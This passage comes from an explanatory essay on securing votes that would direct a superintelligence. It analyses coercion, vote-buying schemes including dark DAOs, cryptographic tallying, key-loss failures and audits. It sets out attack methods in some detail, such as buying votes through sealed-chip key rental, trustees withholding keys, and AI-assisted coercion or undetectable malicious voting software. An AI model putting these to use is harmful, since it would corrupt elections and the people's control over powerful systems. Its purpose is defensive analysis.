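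Predicting her opinions would help him less. If he punishes everyone the system expects to support the command, regardless of how they vote, Anna gains nothing by voting against it. He could still frighten people out of expressing support for it, and perhaps out of voting at all.

Officials have a better chance of protecting privacy in places they can search. If each polling station served 1,000 people, 13 million voters would need 13,000 stations. Observers from opposing sides could check the stations for cameras and transmitters on the morning of the vote and guard them until voting ended, which they could not do in millions of homes.

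Even the TRIP booth becomes less safe when voters can carry powerful AI. Its designers assume that voters cannot do the cryptography in their heads, and they set aside the rare exceptions, whom they call "Ramanujan voters". Suppose a coercer orders Anna to choose her envelope by a rule that depends on the kiosk's first code. Only someone who saw that code before choosing could follow the rule reliably, so the finished slip would show the coercer that the credential was real. Anna cannot calculate the rule unaided, but an AI system could do it for her through a hidden camera and earpiece. Officials would therefore have to search voters for small devices as well as forbid phones.

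A paper ballot in a booth requires fewer precautions, because the voter has no code to read and does not have to hide a credential at home for years or act alone again later. She still has to go to the polling station for every vote, and observers still have to keep cameras out, since a hidden one could record the mark she makes.

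## Stopping the sale of votes

A voting system that lets Anna deceive an employer who threatens her also lets her deceive someone who offers to buy her vote. The buyer can't check how she voted, and a buyer who realizes this won't pay. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) describes two more obstacles to vote buying. It is usually a crime, and a voter who keeps her promise has no guarantee that the buyer will pay.

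A very rich buyer might go ahead anyway. Paying all 5.1 million of the command's supporters $500 each would cost him $2.55 billion, or 0.2% of the $1.26 trillion placeholder budget. He would win if one supporter in 51 felt bound to keep the bargain. Nobody could hide payments to five million people, so he would also need to be out of reach of the police and know that officials would let the result stand.

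### When ballots became secret

Most American states introduced official secret ballots between 1888 and 1896. Heckelman (1995), in *The Effect of the Secret Ballot on Voter Turnout Rates*, estimated that the change lowered turnout in elections for state governor by about seven percentage points. He takes this as a sign that many men had voted only because someone paid them. The new ballots also kept away some men who could not read, so the fall in turnout does not measure bribery alone.

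Until Chile replaced party-printed ballots with an official one in 1958, landowners could hand their workers a party's ballot and watch them cast it. Baland and Robinson (2008), in *Land and Power*, found that right-wing parties had done much better in places where more people depended on landowners, and that this difference disappeared after the reform. They later found that land prices in those places fell by about a quarter after 1958. Buyers of land had apparently been paying partly for control over the workers' votes.

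Vote buying was also widespread in Britain and the United States before the secret ballot, and the sums were small, according to research by Anderson and Tollison summarised in *Vote Buying* (Dekel, Jackson and Wolinsky, 2008). Anderson and Tollison argue that ending it contributed to the later growth in government spending on social policy, since politicians then had to win votes with programmes instead of cash.

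Buyers responded to secrecy by paying for things they could still see. *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (Cox and Kousser, 1981) examined newspapers from New York State. Before the secret ballot, the papers mostly reported payments to men for voting a certain way. Afterwards, they more often reported payments to the other side's supporters for staying home. Buyers can also bring in new voters. *Voter Buying* (2016) reports that Kenya's electoral commission found politicians giving cash to people who moved their registration to another district.

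Both methods would work on the ten-million example. The buyer could pay 200,001 of the command's supporters to stay at home, and he would only have to watch the polling stations to check that they did. Or he could find 200,001 people who dislike the command among the 3 million on the roll who don't usually vote, and pay them $100 each to turn out, which would cost about $20 million. He wouldn't need to see their ballots, because they already agree with him.

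Officials could make voting compulsory, which would leave vote buyers few abstainers to recruit and make staying home an offence. But a small fine would not deter someone who had taken $1,000 to stay home. Hiding who voted would stop buyers from paying people either to vote or to abstain, but it would make false ballots harder to find.

### Moldova in 2024 and 2025

Although Moldovans vote on paper in private booths, their government says a foreign-backed network tried to buy their votes. On 20 October 2024 they voted in a presidential election and a referendum on writing the goal of joining the European Union into the constitution. That month the national police chief, Viorel Cernăuțeanu, accused a network run by Ilan Shor, a fugitive businessman living in Moscow, of sending money to more than 130,000 Moldovans through a Russian state bank. The police estimated the total for September and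 October at about $39 million, or roughly $300 a person. President Maia Sandu said the aim was to buy 300,000 votes. Shor denies wrongdoing.

The referendum passed with 50.35% of the vote, a margin of about 10,500. It would have failed if 5,300 of its supporters had switched sides, a number equal to about 4% of the people who reportedly received money. Nobody knows how many of the recipients voted as the network wanted, or how many would have done so without the money.

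In August 2025 a court sentenced Evghenia Guțul, who governed the Moldovan region of Gagauzia, to seven years in prison for illegally channelling undeclared Russian money to Shor's party. Illegal party funding is easier to prove than the purchase of a particular vote. Before the parliamentary election that September, Sandu said that Russia was spending hundreds of millions of euros to buy hundreds of thousands of votes. This was a claim by one side in the contest, and her party won.

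Moldovan law also lets the police fine people who accept money for their votes. Fines discourage selling, but they give sellers a reason not to report the buyer. Officials who wanted evidence against the organisers could let sellers who came forward keep the money.

### A dollar a vote

*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó 2007) shows that an outsider who can see how people vote can control the result at almost no cost by offering to pay more for a decisive vote than for any other. An earlier version of the paper (Dal Bó 2004) gives the example of a property developer who wants three neighbours to sell a green space that all of them would rather keep. She promises each neighbour a penny for a yes vote, and full compensation if that vote turns out to be decisive. All three vote yes. Two votes would have been enough, so no single vote was decisive, and she pays only three pennies in total.

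In the ten-million example, suppose each supporter of the command would lose $1,000 if it failed. The buyer offers 5,000,002 voters a dollar each to vote against it. He promises another $1,000 to any of them who turns out to be pivotal, meaning that their single vote changed the outcome. Anna, who supports the command, considers the offer.

- The command fails whatever she does. She is a dollar better off if she votes against it.
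- The command passes whatever she does. Again she is a dollar better off if she votes against it.
- Her vote decides. If she votes against the command, she loses $1,000 and receives $1,001.

She gains a dollar in every case, so she doesn't need to guess what other people will do. If all 5,000,002 reason as she does, the command loses by 5,000,002 to 4,999,998. The command would still have lost if any one of them had changed sides, so the buyer owes no compensation. He pays $5,000,002, and the command's 5.1 million supporters together lose $5.1 billion.

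He could pay even less if he knew who the supporters were. Since 4.9 million people already oppose the command, he would need to buy only 100,002 supporters' votes, for about $100,000. A higher threshold barely raises the price. A buyer who wanted to pass a command that needed 60% of the vote would pay about $6 million instead of $5 million.

The trick depends on several assumptions.

- *He can see each vote.* Otherwise he cannot tell who earned the dollar or whose vote was decisive.
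- *Voters believe him.* If exactly 5,000,001 people voted against the command, one fewer would mean a tie, so all of them would be pivotal and he would owe about $5 billion. They must believe that he could and would pay.
- *Voters care only about money and the result.* If voting against her convictions also costs Anna $50 in shame, he has to offer her $51. The price for everyone rises to $255 million, which is about a five-thousandth of the placeholder budget.
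- *Nobody bids against him.* Dal Bó concedes that a rival buyer ends the free ride, but adds that it can survive if entering the contest costs a rival even a little.

*The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015) describes a similar trick, which Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, credits to Andrew Miller. The attack targets a scheme in which people vote on whether a statement is true and software rewards those who vote with the majority. If the reward is $10, the attacker promises $10.01 to everyone who votes falsely, but pays only if the majority votes truthfully.

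| | You vote truthfully | You vote falsely |
|---|---|---|
| Most others vote truthfully | $10 | $10.01 |
| Most others vote falsely | $0 | $10 |

Voting falsely pays better in both rows. If everyone votes falsely, the false answer wins and the attacker owes nothing. Like Dal Bó's developer, the attacker promises large payments for a situation that his promise prevents.

Buterin considers having voters put down large deposits that they lose if they end up in a narrow minority, so the attacker has to promise more. Voters could also agree that 51% of them will vote truthfully and 49% falsely, so that the truth wins and the attacker has to pay the 49%. But each of the 51% would then earn more by joining the others, so the agreement would fail. He admits that a comparable weakness has not destroyed Bitcoin-style blockchains, perhaps because enough people are honest. Enough honest voters could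 also defeat the dollar-a-vote scheme by refusing the money.

### When two buyers compete

A rival buyer doesn't necessarily drive up the price of votes. Dekel and colleagues studied two parties that take turns bidding for votes and cannot withdraw an offer. If each party pays for votes up front, the party that values victory more wins and spends at most the smallest unit of currency on each vote it needs. If that unit is one cent, winning an election with 10 million voters costs at most about $50,000. The other party would have to pay for the votes it had bought even if it lost, so it doesn't start a bidding war that it expects to lose.

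If the parties can only promise payments that they make if they win, the loser pays nothing, so it bids up to what victory is worth to it. The winner has to match that bid, adjusted for which side voters initially preferred. The payments go to voters near the middle, who are the cheapest to win over.

In an example from Dekel and colleagues, two parties bid for the votes of three voters in whole dollars. A victory for party X is worth $3.10 to the first voter and $2.10 to the second. A victory for party Y is worth $5.10 to the third. Party X would pay up to $2.20 to win, and Y up to $4.20. If the parties pay cash up front, Y offers $1 a vote, buys two votes and wins. If they make promises instead, Y has to offer the second voter $3 to overcome her preference for X. X counters with $1, Y raises its offer to $4, X raises its offer to $2, and Y gives up because it would have to offer $5. So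 X wins, as two of the three voters wanted.

When votes are bought with cash, then, the voters' own preferences have no effect on the result. The model assumes that voters ignore the tiny chance that their vote will be decisive and that each party knows fairly well what victory is worth to the other. In a related model with less information, Dekel and colleagues found that the seller receives substantial payments on average. But a defender of the command should not count on a wealthy ally to outbid the buyer. An open market in votes would favour the worst buyer, because someone who intends to keep everything the superintelligence produces values victory more than someone who would share it.

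### Renting out a voting key

A market in votes needs a way for strangers to trade without trusting each other. People have built one for blockchain organisations, because many of these vote in public. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose rules run as software on a blockchain. Its members vote on how to spend its money, usually with one vote per token they own. Manzano Kharman and Smyth (2024) write that vote buying is legal in DAOs and coercion is easy. PSE report that anyone can already buy and sell voting power on Ethereum, and *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* names LobbyFi and Event Horizon among the platforms that arrange it.

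Everyone can see the bribes in open vote markets. Hacking Distributed proposed a hidden version, the dark DAO, which it defines as a decentralised cartel that buys votes "opaquely". Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) built a working prototype in *DAO Decentralization*. It relies on trusted hardware, a chip that runs a program in a sealed area that even the chip's owner cannot read or alter. The chip can also prove to people elsewhere which program it is running.

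1. Anna asks the program to create her voting key. The key never leaves the sealed area, so she can use it only by asking the program to sign things for her.
2. A buyer deposits money with the program and names the vote he wants to influence.
3. Anna accepts his offer. The program checks that she has not already signed a ballot in that vote, and from then on refuses to sign one for her.
4. The program pays her and lets the buyer use the key for that one ballot.
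5. She can still use the key for everything else, such as spending her money or voting on other matters.

Anna and the buyer do not have to trust each other, because she cannot take the money and vote as she likes, and the buyer cannot take her savings and cannot use her vote without paying. On the platform that the prototype targeted, she also cannot get around this by signing a ballot before she joins, because ballots there include details of the proposal that she could not have known in advance.

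The four transactions that a seller needs together cost about a third of a cent in October 2023. At that price, 5,000,002 sellers would pay about $16,400 in fees, so the dollar-a-vote bribe becomes practical. Austgen and colleagues also built a simpler version for people without technical skills, who hold an ordinary-looking token while software auctions the votes behind it and shares out the proceeds.

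Outsiders cannot tell how many votes a dark DAO controls, so its existence could discredit an honest election. Hacking Distributed suggests that someone who expects to lose could run a dark DAO in his opponent's favour and then reveal it. In a vote on a superintelligence, a losing faction could prove that it had bought a few thousand votes for the winning side, and outsiders could not tell how many more had been bought.

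Austgen and colleagues did not consider dark DAOs a current threat, because a few large holders dominate most DAOs and a briber could deal with them directly. They argue that the danger grows as power spreads, because the briber must then reach many people, each of whom will sell her vote cheaply since it hardly affects the result. Power would be spread extremely widely in a vote with ten million equal voters. Dark DAOs also work where each person has one vote, if people create their own keys. Anna could rent out a personhood credential as easily as a token if she had generated it inside a sealed chip.

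Hacking Distributed concludes that the only defence is to control how voters get their keys, so that each voter is certain to have seen her own. A registration office can ensure this by printing credentials on paper. Anna can then give the buyer's program a fake credential, which it cannot distinguish from the real one. MACI's defence, in which a voter secretly replaces her key, fails if a sealed program has held the key from the start, because the program can withhold the signature needed to replace it.

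Austgen and colleagues suggest that voting systems require a proof of complete knowledge, which shows that a voter could have read her whole key and shown it to someone else. A program that keeps the key sealed cannot produce this proof. But the proof depends on the makers of the phones or chips that issue it. Requiring it also achieves little if the ballots are public, because a buyer can wait until the vote closes, see which ballots stand, and pay then.

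Dark DAOs have weaknesses too. In 2018 they needed a licence from the chip maker Intel, which was unlikely to approve such software, though Hacking Distributed predicted that other hardware would remove this need. Attackers have also found ways to extract secrets from sealed chips.

Trusted hardware could also make it easier to sell votes cast in a polling booth. A buyer can ask for a photograph of the marked ballot, but this is weaker evidence than it used to be, because the voter can fake one with an AI system. A camera with a sealed chip that signs its pictures would make such photographs convincing again.

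### Paying everyone if one side wins

A buyer can buy votes without seeing anyone's ballot by making payment depend on the result. For example, he can promise every voter $1,001 if the command fails. Anna would lose $1,000 from its failure, but with the payment she gains $1, so she votes against the command even though her ballot is secret.

Dal Bó found that with secret ballots such a buyer has to compensate a majority in full. In the ten-million example, most of the majority he needs already agrees with him, but he cannot identify the 100,001 people he has to convert. Paying all ten million costs $10 billion, about 2,000 times the price with visible votes. Few ordinary elections are worth that much to anyone, but control of a superintelligence could be, and the buyer could pay out of what it produced.

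| What the buyer wins | Most he could promise each of 10 million voters |
|---|---|
| One project worth $200 million | $20 |
| A week's control | $2,400 |
| A year's control | $126,000 |
| Permanent control | $2.5 million |

If every adult on Earth had a vote, the same prizes would be divided among about 6 billion people. Permanent control would still be worth about $4,200 per voter, which is almost four years' income for someone who lives on $3 a day.

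Even if a buyer paid every voter more than they lost from the result, people outside the electorate, including those not yet born, would bear the consequences without being paid. Some economists might still see nothing wrong with the sale, since every voter would come out ahead. But voters would have to put a price on losing control of the superintelligence, perhaps forever, and nobody has experience to base that price on.

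The promise also resembles an ordinary campaign pledge. Parties offer tax cuts and pensions to millions of people, and voters who want them vote for those parties. A pledge is less dangerous because it normally comes out of taxes, so voters know they will pay for part of it. A legislature also has to pass it, courts can review it, and a politician who breaks it has to face the voters again.

The vote buyer's main difficulty is that once he commands a superintelligence, he may never face the voters again, so he has little reason to pay them. He cannot deposit $1.26 trillion in advance because he doesn't have it yet, and sensible voters would heavily discount his promise.

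A vote buyer can overcome voters' doubts that he will pay if the rules let him write the payment into the command itself, because the superintelligence would then carry it out. Suppose there are ten million voters, the system produces $1.26 trillion a year, and a proposal divides this equally among 5,000,001 named voters. Each of them would get about $252,000, instead of the $126,000 they would get if everyone received an equal share. They could pass the proposal without breaking a law or showing anyone a ballot, and the other 4,999,999 voters would get nothing.

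The rules could require the superintelligence to divide any payments equally among everyone, whichever side wins a vote. Limiting each command to one subject would also stop anyone from attaching a payment to an unrelated proposal. Lifting the equal-shares rule would have to require a larger majority, as with other limits on commands.

Outsiders could still make private promises to pay voters. If officials voided any result that such a promise might have bought, anyone who expected to lose could publish a fake promise in the other side's name and have the vote cancelled. It would be better to ban the payments and seize them, since a buyer would have to make millions of them after the vote, when the police would know what to look for. This would not work if the buyer controlled the superintelligence by then.

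The buyer could also reward smaller groups. *Pivotal Patronage* (2009) analyses parties that reward whole precincts for their support, and argues that competition for the prize gives people a reason to vote even when they have almost no chance of deciding the election. Suppose the buyer promises $1,000 to each voter at every polling station where most ballots oppose the command. With 13,000 stations, about 769 people vote at each. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, Anna has a one in 35 chance of deciding whether her station gets the money, so voting against the command adds about $29 to her expected payment. If the reward depended on the result across the whole electorate, her chance of deciding it would be at most about one in 4,000, and her vote would add at most about 25 cents.

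Officials could publish totals only for areas of 100,000 voters, which would cut the value of her vote against the command to about $2.50. But observers who watched the ballots at one station want that station's total so they can compare it with what they saw.

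## Counting the votes and guarding the keys

When voting closes in the example, the bulletin board holds 10 million encrypted ballots. Officials can add the ballots while they are still encrypted and decrypt only the sum, or shuffle them until nobody knows whose is whose and then decrypt each one. Either way, somebody has to hold a private key that can also decrypt individual ballots.

### Adding encrypted ballots

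Anna, Boris and Clara make their ballots with the small ElGamal numbers from earlier. The public key is 8, the private key is 6, and each result is reduced to its remainder after division by 23. Anna and Boris vote for the command and post (10, 7) and (20, 11). Clara votes against it, using 2 as her random number, and posts (2, 18).

1. Anyone can multiply the three first numbers. 10 × 20 × 2 is 400, which leaves 9.
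2. Anyone can multiply the three second numbers. 7 × 11 × 18 is 1,386, which leaves 6. The encrypted total is therefore (9, 6).
3. The holder of the private key raises 9 to the power 6, which leaves the mask, 3.
4. Anyone can look for the number that leaves 6 when multiplied by 3. It is 2, which is 5 to the power 2, so two people voted for the command.

Only the third step needs a secret, so only that step needs a proof. The key holder must show that she turned 9 into 3 by raising it to the same power that turns 5 into the public key, 8.

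1. She picks a random number, say 4, raises both 5 and 9 to that power, and publishes the results, 4 and 6.
2. Her software scrambles the published numbers into a question, say 2.
3. She multiplies the question by her private key, adds her random number and publishes the answer, 16. Nobody can work back to the key without knowing her random number.
4. Anyone can check that 5 to the power 16 matches 4 × 8², since both leave 3. They can also check that 9 to the power 16 matches 6 × 3², since both leave 8.

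Suppose she claims that the mask is 15, which would turn the total into one vote. The last check then compares 8 with 6 × 15², which leaves 16, so the check fails and exposes the fraud. To pass it, she would have to know the question before she published her first two numbers.

Helios counts votes this way. The voter's browser encrypts a separate 0 or 1 for each possible answer. After voting closes, the server multiplies the encrypted ballots, and the trustees decrypt the totals and post their proofs. With 10 million ballots, the search in the fourth step covers at most 10 million possibilities, which takes a computer seconds.

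Adding up votes works only when the possible answers are fixed in advance, so it can't be used for written suggestions. Schemes with fake credentials also have to discard individual ballots before the count, so they need to shuffle them.

### Shuffling ballots

A mix network is a chain of servers that each shuffle the ballots. David Chaum published the idea in 1981. Each server multiplies every ballot by a fresh encryption of zero, which changes how the ballot looks but not the vote inside. Anna's ballot, multiplied by (5, 8), becomes (4, 10). With other random numbers, Boris's becomes (22, 5) and Clara's becomes (8, 13). The server posts the three in a new order, Boris, Clara, Anna, and the trustees decrypt them as "for", "against" and "for". An observer cannot match the new list to the old one without the server's random numbers. A spy would need the records of every server in the chain,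 so one honest server is enough to hide who cast which ballot.

A dishonest server could slip in a ballot of its own in place of Anna's. Observers can catch this without learning the order.

1. The server shuffles the original ballots a second time, with different random numbers, and posts this shadow list too.
2. The scrambling function tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the server reveals how it got from the original list to the shadow list. On tails, it reveals how to get from the shadow list to the final one.
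4. Observers repeat the calculation.

If the server replaced a ballot, the shadow list can match the original or the final list but not both, so the server has a 50% chance of passing each round. An honest server never reveals both steps, so nobody can trace a ballot all the way through. Twenty rounds would cut a cheat's chance to about one in a million, but that is too few here because the coin is software. A cheat can repeat the whole proof on his own computer until the tosses favor him, and a million attempts take little computing time. With 128 rounds he would need about 3 × 10³⁸ attempts. The first version of Helios shuffled its ballots and used a proof of this kind. Newer mix networks use much shorter proofs.

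The original ballots stay on the board after either kind of count. Whoever holds the private key can still decrypt them one by one, and Helios lists a name or an alias beside each.

### Splitting the key

In Helios, each trustee creates a private key, and the election's public key is the product of the trustees' public keys. Suppose three trustees pick the private keys 1, 2 and 3. Working modulo 23, each raises 5 to her private key, which gives public keys of 5, 2 and 10 and a product of 8. To decrypt the total (9, 6), each trustee raises 9 to her private key, which gives 9, 12 and 16. The product of these is 3, the mask, although no trustee ever held the combined private key, 6. If the third trustee loses her key, the other two can't decrypt the total, because any total is still possible.

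A method that Adi Shamir published in 1979 lets any two of three trustees open the count. In a simple example, the private key is 6, the height at zero of a straight line that rises by 4 at each step. The trustees receive the line's heights at one, two and three, which are 10, 14 and 18. Any two of them can trace the line back to 6, but one height alone is consistent with every possible key. If the rules require three trustees, designers use a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use modular arithmetic, and the trustees combine partial results instead of rebuilding the key. They also have to create the line jointly, because anyone who drew it alone would know the key.

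Suppose each of three trustees has an independent 2% chance of losing her key and a 5% chance of being corrupt. If all three must cooperate, the count fails when anyone loses a key, a chance of 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%. If two are enough, it fails only when at least two lose their keys, a chance of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or 0.12%. But then two corrupt trustees can break the secrecy of the votes, instead of all three being needed, so the chance of a breach rises from 0.0125% to 0.73%.

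| Trustees needed | Lost keys stop the count | Corrupt trustees can read ballots | Refusals that block the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 5.9% | 0.0125% | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.12% | 0.73% | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.008% | 0.12% | 3 |
| 5 of 9 | 0.00004% | 0.003% | 5 |

Three of five is better than two of three on every measure, but it requires finding two more reliable people. The difference grows as votes become more frequent. If the trustees make new keys every week, the chance of at least one unreadable result in ten years is 46% with two of three and 4% with three of five.

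Corrupt trustees cannot change the total, because they would have to prove that a false mask is correct. They can still withhold the total, though. When one refusal is enough, an attacker who wants to block a command needs only one accomplice who claims to have lost her key, and nobody can prove that she still has it. She can also wait until the other trustees have posted their partial results, privately add her own to learn the outcome, and claim the loss only if the command passed.

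The small percentages in the table depend on the trustees failing independently, but an attacker after a superintelligence would approach all of them. Suppose there is a one in 18 chance that such an attacker exists, and that he has a 90% chance of corrupting each trustee. Each trustee still has a 5% chance of being corrupt, but the chance that all three are corrupt rises to 4%, over 300 times the figure in the table. For five of nine, the chance rises from 0.003% to 5.6%. Adding trustees hardly helps against this attacker. A single flaw in the software that generates everyone's keys would have the same effect.

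Officials can make the trustees harder to capture together by choosing people from opposing sides and different countries, who use different equipment. If each side appoints two of five trustees and the fifth is neutral, requiring four to decrypt the ballots prevents either side from reading them without an opponent's help, but it also lets either side's two trustees stop the count.

### Two elections that nobody could open

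In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) used Helios to fill seven positions and required the keys of all three trustees to decrypt the result. One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his private key. The ballots were intact, but no one could read the result, so the association had to void the election. *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) quotes the association's explanation that the rule was there to stop two trustees from colluding, and that the loss was an "honest but unfortunate human mistake".

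The association immediately started a new election in which two of the three keys would be enough, according to heise online's *WTF*. It also set a procedure for managing keys, and Yung resigned as a trustee. A reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that two trustees can now collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent, and another recommended requiring three of five keys.

The Swiss canton of Basel-Stadt had a similar failure in the federal votes of 8 March 2026. About 10,300 voters abroad and 30 with disabilities could vote online, and officials could not decrypt 2,048 votes. Swissinfo's *E-Voting-Debakel in Basel* quotes a government spokesman saying that officials had three USB sticks, each with the correct code, and none worked. If each stick had an independent 2% chance of failing, all three would fail about eight times in a million. But one office had handled all three, so their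 failures may not have been independent. PCtipp's *Zulassungen für die Abstimmung vom 14. Juni 2026 erteilt* (2026) reports that the Federal Chancellery traced the problem to irregularities in how the canton handled the PIN-protected sticks and found no connection with Swiss Post's voting system. Other cantons responded by adding different types of storage and stricter checklists.

Basel-Stadt dropped a plan to offer online voting to 30% of its voters that summer and suspended its trials until the end of the year. SRF reported that the canton announced an external investigation and that prosecutors opened a case on suspicion of electoral fraud. The coverage so far does not show that either investigation has publicly established what went wrong or whether anyone committed a crime. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026), from 30 November, attributes the continuing suspension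 to a technical breakdown and gives no findings from either investigation. The cantonal government had accepted in March that it had violated the political rights of a voter living abroad. She also wanted it to address her charge that the chancellery had neglected its duty of care, but the Federal Supreme Court declared her appeal inadmissible.

The lost votes did not affect the outcome in Basel because the results were clear, but lost votes could easily change a result elsewhere. In the canton of Graubünden, 18.4% of the votes on 29 November arrived electronically. If 2 million people in the ten-million example voted online and 56% of them supported the command, losing their ballots would turn a win by 200,000 into a defeat, 3,980,000 to 4,020,000. An opponent who expected online voters to favour the command could cause this defeat just by ruining some USB sticks.

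### What depends on a problem being hard

Even if trustees guard their keys perfectly, the ballots will lose their secrecy if someone finds a way to calculate the private key from the public one. Nobody has proved that this calculation is hard, but cryptographers assume it is because decades of attempts have failed.

In a Helios election, an attacker who could calculate private keys from public keys could read every ballot on the board. He still could not forge the total, because the proof of decryption has to stop even the trustees, who already know the private key, from cheating. In Belenios he could also calculate voters' private keys from the published list and sign ballots for abstainers, though only while voting was open. Some of the shorter shuffle proofs also depend on the same problem being hard, so a server that could solve it could swap ballots undetected.

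The proofs also depend on the scrambling function. If a cheater could control its output, he could choose the question in advance and forge a proof of any total.

An attacker who breaks the encryption ten years after an election learns how people voted, but the result stands and the command was genuine. An attacker who forges the count must do it while officials are counting and, if he succeeds, controls the superintelligence. Forgery is far worse, but fear of later decryption can also change a result. A command with 51% support fails if one in 51 of its supporters votes against it because she fears that its opponents will one day read her ballot, even if no one ever breaks the encryption.

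### Everlasting privacy and post-quantum ballots

Everlasting privacy removes that fear because voters post numbers that fit either vote. Suppose the public numbers are 5 and 10. To vote for the command, Anna picks a random number, 2, and posts the remainder when 5 × 10² is divided by 23, which is 17. If she had voted against it with 17 as her random number, she would have posted the remainder of 10¹⁷, which is also 17. Even an attacker with unlimited computing power learns nothing about her vote from her entry.

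Officials can multiply all the entries and open only the product by publishing the total and the sum of the random numbers. But anyone who can work out that 10 is 5 to the power 3 can find the second random number and open Anna's entry the other way. A forger has to do this before officials publish the total, because nobody would believe a different total afterwards.

Voters still have to send the trustees their votes and random numbers, in encrypted messages that do not appear on the board. A government that records internet traffic could decrypt those messages later, so the privacy is everlasting only against people who see just the board.

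Post-quantum encryption addresses only the danger of a large quantum computer, which could calculate ElGamal and RSA private keys using a method Peter Shor found in 1994. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first replacements in 2024, and most of them rely on the difficulty of lattice problems, such as finding the nearest point in a grid with hundreds of dimensions. Cryptographers have designed voting systems that add or shuffle lattice ballots, but counting them is harder. Each ballot contains a little random noise, which accumulates as officials add the ballots, so the encryption must use numbers large enough that the noise from 10 million ballots does not obscure the total. The trustees' partial results can also leak their keys unless the trustees add more noise. These requirements make ballots and proofs much larger.

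Officials would have to switch to lattice encryption before the first vote, since no upgrade protects ballots that an attacker has already copied. Even then, new mathematics could break the encryption. SIKE, another candidate to replace today's encryption, had survived years of scrutiny when Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke it in 2022 with a program that ran for about an hour on one core of an ordinary processor. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would break lattice encryption too or find that the underlying problems really are hard.

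### What AI systems have broken so far

As far as is publicly known, no AI system had broken full-strength ElGamal or the new lattice standards by late 2026. Published machine-learning attacks on ciphers themselves have mostly targeted weakened versions. In 2019 Aron Gohr used a neural network to attack a version of the small cipher Speck reduced from 22 rounds to 11. In 2022 Emily Wenger and co-authors trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, to recover lattice keys, but the keys were short and almost entirely zeros. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then, so these results are a poor guide to what current systems could do.

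AI systems have had more success against the programs that carry out encryption. Google reported in 2024 that tests written with AI had exposed a flaw, probably two decades old, in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet relies on. The security company AISLE says that its AI system found all 12 flaws that OpenSSL's maintainers announced in January 2026. A similar flaw in the software on a trustee's laptop could expose her key even if the mathematics were sound.

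The lack of a public break is also weak evidence that no one has broken ElGamal, because anyone who could read the ballots would have a strong reason to keep that secret until an important vote.

Everlasting privacy is a riskier choice in a vote on commands to a superintelligence because the system already exists when voting opens. If the superintelligence, or someone using it, could solve the problem behind such a scheme in an afternoon, they could forge the count. In a Helios-style vote, the same discovery would make everyone's ballot readable, but the count would survive as long as the scrambling function held. Because a forged count would give the forger control of the superintelligence, officials who must choose between protecting ballot secrecy and protecting the count should protect the count. They should also leave voters' names off the board to limit what a later break would expose.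 This makes false ballots harder to find, as in Belenios, so officials would still need evidence that does not depend on mathematics.

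## Auditing the result against physical evidence

Paper ballots can provide evidence that does not depend on mathematics. Software cannot change a mark that a voter has made on paper, and anyone who can read can help count the ballots. Machines can do the first count, as long as people check it against the paper.

### Checking the result instead of the software

In 2008 Rivest published his own version of the paper on software independence that he had written with Wack. He asks the reader to imagine an attacker who can secretly replace any program in the voting system with his own. If the attacker can then change the outcome without fear of detection, the system depends on its software. Rivest starts from this assumption because nobody can realistically find every error in a large program. His maxim is "Verify the election results, not the voting system." The assumption suits a vote on commands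 to a superintelligence, since a capable AI system might write a malicious program that no human reviewer could recognise.

Test votes on election day cannot replace paper records. The malicious program could record votes correctly until an accomplice posing as a voter signals that the election is real, for example by touching a blank corner of the screen. Even if a test exposes the program, officials without paper records cannot correct the result and have to repeat the election.

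In *Evidence-Based Elections*, Stark and Wagner (2012) combine a software-independent system with two checks. In a compliance audit, officials use seals, logs and ballot counts to show that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots. In a risk-limiting audit, people read randomly drawn ballots to check who won. According to Election Academy (2012), a University of Minnesota blog, Stark and Wagner want it reported when an election cannot produce convincing evidence of who won. In his slides, *Risk-Limiting Audits and Evidence-Based Elections*, Stark calls for a new election in that case.

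### How a risk-limiting audit works

Stark (2022) defines the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit fails to correct a wrong outcome before it becomes final. With a 5% limit, if the announced result is wrong, the audit has at least a 95% chance of leading to a full hand count that corrects it. This does not mean that the announced result has a 5% chance of being wrong.

In the ten-million example, an audit could run as follows.

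1. Officials publish a ballot manifest, a list of how many ballots each box holds. Lindeman and Stark (2012), in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*, give an example with 227 ballots in the first batch and 903 in the second. Ballot number 1,000 is then the 773rd ballot in the second batch.
2. They publish the risk limit and, if they have it, the machine's record of each ballot.
3. People from both sides meet in public and roll a ten-sided die 20 times. The 20 digits are the random seed.
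4. Software scrambles the seed together with the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, and turns each output into a ballot number. Anyone can repeat the calculation.
5. Auditors fetch those ballots, and people from both sides read them.
6. The audit stops when the ballots satisfy a stopping rule fixed in advance. Otherwise the auditors draw more, if necessary until they have counted every ballot by hand.

The dice that set the seed for drawing ballots must be rolled after the records are final. An attacker who learned the seed first could make the records of the drawn ballots accurate and falsify the others. Observers also have to watch the roll in person, because AI can now generate a convincing live video of someone rolling dice.

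### How many ballots the auditors need

A comparison audit checks each drawn ballot against the machine's record of that ballot. The sample size depends on the diluted margin, which is the winner's lead divided by all ballots cast. Here it is 200,000 divided by 10 million, or 0.02. *Auditing Indian Elections* (2019) gives a stopping rule that, when the auditors find no errors, reduces to

n = 2γ × ln(1/α) / μ

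where n is the number of ballots, α the risk limit, μ the diluted margin and γ a constant slightly above 1, usually 1.03905. At a 5% risk limit, ln(1/0.05) is 2.996, so the auditors need 312 ballots. At one in a million they need 1,436.

A simple calculation gives almost the same numbers. A wrong record moves the margin by at most two votes, so if the command actually failed to win, at least 1% of the records must be wrong. The chance that 312 random ballots include none with a wrong record is 0.99^312, or 4.3%.

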